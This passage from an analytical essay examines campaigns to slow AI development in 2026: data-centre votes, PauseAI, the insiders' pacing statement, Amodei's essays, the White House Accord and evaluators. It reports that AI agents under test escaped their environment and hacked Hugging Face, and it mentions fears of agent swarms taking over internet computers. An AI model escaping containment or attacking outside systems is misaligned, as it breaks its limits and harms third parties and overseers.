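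States can do more, because a developer cannot avoid a state's rules by moving a few miles. Cleanview found that nine states, with 41 percent of planned capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), Rystad Energy nevertheless expects little delay, because only 16 percent of the capacity it expects developers to build still needs approval. Pauses are also easy to lift. Texas stopped issuing permits in September and resumed on November 17, though its next governor has promised a new pause.

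Rystad Energy thinks new charges for connecting to the grid will matter for longer. From January 2027 Virginia will require data centres to sign 14-year contracts and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. Such rules address residents' complaint about bills and discourage speculative projects, but the richest AI companies can afford them.

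The votes got the industry's attention. WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* quotes a spokesman for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, as saying that his industry needed to keep "building trust with the communities". Another industry group announced a voluntary pledge to be open and to spare local power and water supplies. Campaigners in Ohio have learned not to depend on pledges and are collecting signatures for a 2027 vote on a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts statewide.

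### Protesters who want AI development to stop

A few groups outside the industry share its founders' fear of extinction. The best known is PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023. It wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models until someone can show they are safe. Its members generally think that joining a lab to make it safer helps the lab compete to build more powerful AI, so they lobby politicians and demonstrate outside company offices instead. Stop AI, a more confrontational group, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London.

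None of this has made a lab pause. PauseAI has had more success with politicians. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter it had organised, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

AI safety protests are small. When a coalition called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, it drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Its modest demand was that each chief executive commit to a pause if all the others did. Opponents of data centres held 142 protests in 42 states on one weekend that July.

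Transformer blames the AI safety movement's own habits for this weakness. For years its members preferred long blog posts and private meetings with executives and officials, partly because they feared that public attention would set off a race. That left them with few supporters to call on when private persuasion failed. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the movement would never match the industry's money and influence unless it allied with people angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety or data centres. On this view, concern about extinction may need a larger coalition to reach the political agenda, since extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll.

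The policy commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He fears that a movement that tries to address everyone's complaints would drop existential risk, the one problem it exists to address. He also thinks the demands that draw crowds, such as a moratorium on data centres, may be poor policy. In his view, the movement's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's general support for regulation, and a clumsy populist campaign could lose both.

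The November votes provide evidence for both McCoy's view and Leicht's. Anger about data centres mobilised far more people than fear of extinction ever has, as McCoy would expect. But the resulting measures concern electricity, water and permits, and a company could comply with all of them and still train a model that nobody can control, which is Leicht's worry.

Senator Bernie Sanders offers some evidence that a populist can campaign on both data centres and superintelligence. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on data centres, and in February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI's offices. That September he appeared with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, at a conference in Washington. Texas Public Radio reports that Sanders asked for an immediate pause in AI development, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with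 China. Bannon wanted slower development and a national regulator, but would cut China off from American AI altogether. Their alliance is broad but has no agreed plan, and Congress has passed neither man's proposals.

Wider anger also carries a danger for campaigners, because an organisation that asks governments to trust its judgement can lose a lot from one violent attack, even if it had no part in it. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction and posted messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally, but Transformer found people with no connection to the movement cheering it online.

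### Were these demands easier to grant?

| Group | Acceptance | New advantages | Can the company undo the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters | Yes, though the studios already bargained with the union | Yes on writing and credit, very little on training | Not before May 2030 without the union |
| Authors | Yes, Anthropic negotiated a settlement | Yes on piracy, no on training | No, unless an appeal overturns it |
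| Families | Character.AI settled, OpenAI disputed the Raines' claim | Substantial changes for young users | Yes, except where a law requires them |
| Data centre neighbours | Partial: some developers offer talks, others sue | Yes against many future projects, seldom against approved ones | Not alone, but it can sue or build elsewhere |
| PauseAI and similar groups | From some politicians, not from the labs | No | There is nothing to undo |

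The writers and authors got a full response to part of what they asked for. The Raines' case looks like pre-emption, because OpenAI changed its product while rejecting their complaint. Residents who blocked a project before it had permits also got what they wanted, whether or not the developer agreed to talk to them. PauseAI's campaign would count as collapse if it ended today.

Insiders could reasonably call this comparison unfair, because none of the successful groups asked a lab to stop improving its models. Anthropic could pay the authors and keep developing its models, and Character.AI said that fewer than a tenth of its users were under 18. A lab that paused would risk its lead, its investors' money and perhaps its existence. These groups are also among the best known, and outsiders whose lawsuits or petitions failed early tend to be forgotten.

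The objection is largely right. PauseAI has no ties to the companies and asked for a halt, and it did no better than the pause letter that some insiders signed in 2023. The data centre campaigns also support it, since they win in individual towns but have hardly affected the total supply of computing power, and limiting that supply would come closest to a slowdown. Insiders have also won when they asked for less, as when OpenAI's departing staff got back their right to criticise the company.

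A fairer comparison is between the screenwriters and the Google employees who protested against Project Maven, because both groups wanted limits on how a company used AI and got most of them. Google deleted its ban on weapons work in 2025 without needing anyone's consent. The studios would have needed the union's agreement to remove the writers' protections in 2026, and they left those protections in place.

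Google gave up more than the studios did. It turned down military contracts that could have been worth billions of dollars, while the studios gave up a tool that could not yet write a good script. The studios will have more reason to want those terms changed in 2030 if AI can write one by then for a fraction of a writer's fee.

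## The 2026 calls from inside the industry to slow down

PauseAI had spent three years asking the labs to stop, and none of them had. In the summer of 2026, many of the labs' employees, and then several of their chief executives, asked for the milder step of developing AI more slowly. They were responding to an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July. AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models.

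### One request from 1,171 employees

On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked only that the US government back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", meaning ways to control how fast AI advances once it does much of its own development. They argued that the labs may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and there is no way to slow them all at once.

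The statement had 1,171 signatories on July 29. Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. Other signatories included Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and two Google DeepMind leaders, chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Two years earlier, the *Right to Warn* letter had 13 signatories.

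The signatories' comments, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, show that they did not all want the same thing. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately slowing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

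The companies could easily agree because the employees had addressed the government, not their employers, and had asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, and Sam Altman said in an interview the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Gold in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Meta declined to comment.

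### Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic on September 8 and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Within days his post had more than 100 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that more senior people had been saying much the same since 2023. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that the world was in peril, and about a million people saw his warning in the first two days.

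Coxon also had support from colleagues who had not resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Another safety researcher there, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. By contrast, the OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter while still working there all did so anonymously.

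Politicians from both parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence.

### Amodei's three steps

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every frontier lab to act as if the incident had been its own.

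Anthropic has not always followed that advice. According to a list by Nathan Calvin of Encode, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company wrote to Congress that incidents in which its models had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, not misaligned goals. It later retracted the claim.

Amodei's plan had three steps, which did not have to happen in strict order:

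- Each frontier lab takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, who check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

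Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The other two steps depend on it, because a lab that agrees to slow down needs a way to know that its rivals have slowed down too. The second step also faces a legal obstacle, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver to let the labs discuss safety.

He said that pacing did not mean halting. He also thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He is probably right about laboratory work. But the employees complained in their July statement that governance tools were missing, such as ways to verify an agreement between countries, and governments could have started developing those in 2023 without a dangerous model to study.

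### Who agreed

The heads of the other leading labs backed Amodei almost immediately. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects their answers. Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work, and mentioned his own proposal for an industry standards body that would test models with federal agencies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported outside auditors and wanted mechanisms to make the idea "more than just talk", but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

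David Sacks, the investor who advises President Trump on AI, asked why the companies needed the government. He wrote that the easiest way for them to avoid superintelligence was to agree among themselves not to create it, and he compared their demand for regulation to blackmail. His argument has some merit, because any lab can slow its own work without permission. A joint agreement is harder because of competition law and because no lab wants to stop while its rivals continue. Altman partly conceded the point the next day, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start making its work safer.

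Jensen Huang of Nvidia had not responded to the essay by then, but days earlier he had accused the labs of stirring up fear about security to sell their security products. Nvidia sells chips to all the labs, so it would probably lose more money from a slowdown than most companies would.

The two governments that the third step most depended on turned it down within days of its publication. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman replied that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize. In China, the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep America's monopoly.

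### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House and signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Huang. The accord took its name from an order he gave the same day, telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Nadella attended but did not sign, and neither did the heads of several other technology companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

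The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. First, each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures they do not break into other systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

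Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose its own.

| What insiders had asked for | What the accord contains |
|---|---|
| An international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
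| Common safety standards | Regular meetings to set standards and best practices |
| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nothing |
| A narrow waiver from competition law for talks about safety | Nothing |
| Agreements with authoritarian governments | Nothing, though the White House set up a separate hotline with China for reporting incidents |
| Rules that bind every frontier lab | A remark that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time" |

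The accord includes the insiders' proposals on checking but none on speed. The checking was not entirely new, since seven companies had promised the Biden White House in 2023 that outside experts would test their models. The accord goes further by covering training as well as release and by making a board committee responsible.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the document only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg described the document as a starting point for industry-wide standards. Huang said that safety is how companies earn trust, which was more conciliatory than his remarks in early September but required no concession from him.

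While they were at the White House, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about safety months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. If the report is right, OpenAI already had staff doing the job of the accord's second layer, which is to notice danger, but its managers didn't act on the warnings. An internal team with no power to stop a test could fail in the same way.

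### Evaluators, delays and five principles

Anthropic quickly kept its promise about evaluators. Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, have had nearly the same access to new Claude models as Anthropic's employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

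On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's record share sale, Amodei announced in a second essay that the company was delaying its next model. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, in November. It postponed the start by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if the safeguards are not good enough by then. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and was continuing smaller research projects during the delay.

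Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes the next generation more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would buy. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. In the group's model, the six-week delay puts off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues while the big training run waits. If the company keeps to the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress, the rule would delay the full automation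 of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four, because it applies again with every new model. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the six-week delay, the more dramatic announcement, matters less than the 14-day rule.

The essay's main subject was legislation. Amodei proposed five principles for any law on frontier AI:

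- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, or training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- Every frontier lab accepts embedded evaluators.
- Labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator can extend the wait.
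- The government can stop a lab from training or using a model above a set level of ability if its safety and security have not kept pace.

Under the fourth principle, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a model before using it to improve a successor. Lifland's group expects such a rule to delay the automation of AI research by about two months. The group supports the rule but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. It thinks this would require an international agreement, because America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

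Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Allowing stricter state laws is hard to reconcile with the draft bill Anthropic had circulated earlier in the year, which would have overridden many of them.

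These principles are far stronger than the accord and overlap with the federal bills Democrats had proposed by December. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

Both leading companies have meanwhile kept releasing their best models, and they describe this approach as slowing development without stopping it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it postponed its next training run, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

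### Regulators who can compel answers

Some agencies already have legal powers over the labs. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The FTC had begun the inquiry that summer and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

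The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as December, Bloomberg reported on December 4. Both had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. But the investigations would concern what the companies have already done, and neither agency has ordered anyone to slow down.

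### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, believes that Amodei's fears are genuine and still does not want him in charge of the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his financial interests cannot be made to agree, and that Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling shares in his company. (Altman did put off OpenAI's share sale, saying he wanted to be able to make confident decisions about safety.)

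Karpf's best argument is that evaluators without government power behind them depend on the company's goodwill. Amodei had compared evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks put up with supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Pay is also a problem, because Anthropic offers even junior staff around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn far less will be tempted to apply for jobs there, while those who earn as much will probably get the money from people with a stake in the company. He thinks monitoring without government enforcement would resemble the work of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

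Anthropic's two evaluators each show one side of this dilemma. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it has only six people inside a very large company and many personal ties to the staff. Accenture has plenty of people, but Anthropic pays it $200 million a year. Even so, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's risk report in November, whereas Arthur Andersen never publicly contradicted Enron. METR could not prevent Anthropic's redactions, though a government supervisor might have been able to.

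In the September essay, Amodei called regulating all American frontier labs the most effective way to slow down, and in November he asked that the government be able to stop his own company's training runs. Karpf therefore goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. But until such regulation becomes law, Anthropic decides for itself how much to slow down.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes the plan as a way for a few companies to limit competition. It cites the proposed waiver from competition law, the burden that rules would place on newcomers, and the money the labs could save on training if none of them had to fear being overtaken. It compares the plan to the National Recovery Administration, the New Deal agency that let industries fix prices and output. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with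 the big labs, also called the plan "a cartel by any other name".

The waiver deserves this suspicion, because rivals who meet to discuss safety can easily discuss prices too. A law could reduce that risk by requiring officials to attend and the minutes to be published. The argument about saving money fits OpenAI and xAI, which are losing money, better than Anthropic, which had reported two profitable quarters in a row. It also overlooks that if the rules apply only to the most capable models, as Amodei proposes, a company that is behind can catch up while the leaders wait. A cartel would have little reason to want that unless its members expected the rules to reach their competitors before those competitors caught up.

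A third group of critics suspects a campaign. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, argues that effective altruists used the Hugging Face incident, the July statement and Coxon's resignation to build support for a slowdown. It found ties to the movement among the leaders or funders of Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, the two non-profits that helped with the statement, and among the METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated the incident in August. It also points out that Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted. Calvin and Daniel Kokotajlo were among the first to repost Coxon's post.

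The timing is good evidence that Coxon had help preparing his announcement, as people who expose a powerful employer often do. It does not show that anything he said was false. The movement also did not create the incident, which OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed themselves. News reports at the time named both non-profits that organised the July statement, so they were hardly hidden. The theory also cannot easily explain why Musk and Altman, who have each fought with people in the movement, backed Amodei within hours.

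### Would anyone have listened without the break-in?

Coxon's post reached at least 16 times as many people as Leike's had two years earlier, though Coxon was less senior and made much the same argument. Something other than the argument must therefore account for most of the difference.

Lichtenberg looks to public anger about data centres, which tracking by several organisations shows becoming a majority view in February and March 2026. The polls from the weeks around Coxon's resignation support that:

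| Poll | What people answered |
|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 64 percent said it is not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate" |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 77 percent were worried about higher electricity rates |
| Gallup, and The Economist/YouGov | 71 percent or more opposed a data centre in their area |

These questions are about data centres and bills, so the results are weak evidence of support for a slowdown. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its noise may have no view on whether a lab should delay its next model. But the results do show that by September a politician could criticise the AI industry without much risk.

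Lichtenberg offers a second explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more believable the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others come to believe it too. A cascade can start from something as trivial as which accounts share a post first. It can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so on this view the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

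The Hugging Face incident probably mattered more than either. The July statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed it, Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons, and members of Congress introduced bills in response within days. It also influenced the accord, in which the most specific promise is that the companies' models will not hack other systems. The accord does not include the insiders' own demand, the ability to slow down. This fits Jack Goldstone's finding that challengers succeed in crises, however well they organise.

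The accident explains only part of the industry's response, because insiders proposed what to do about it. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, and two weeks later six companies had agreed to a weaker version. Without the insiders, the same accident might have led only to tighter security around test environments.

The insiders easily passed Gamson's first test, acceptance. Most were already senior people in the companies they were criticising, and the president invited their most prominent member to the White House two weeks after refusing that member's request. On the second test, new advantages, they had won better checking by December, and a short delay by Anthropic, but no agreement between companies or countries to slow down. So far the result is co-optation, with Anthropic a partial exception. Anthropic's delay will mean more if the safeguards are not ready in January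 and it still waits, because by then its new shareholders will be expecting the model.
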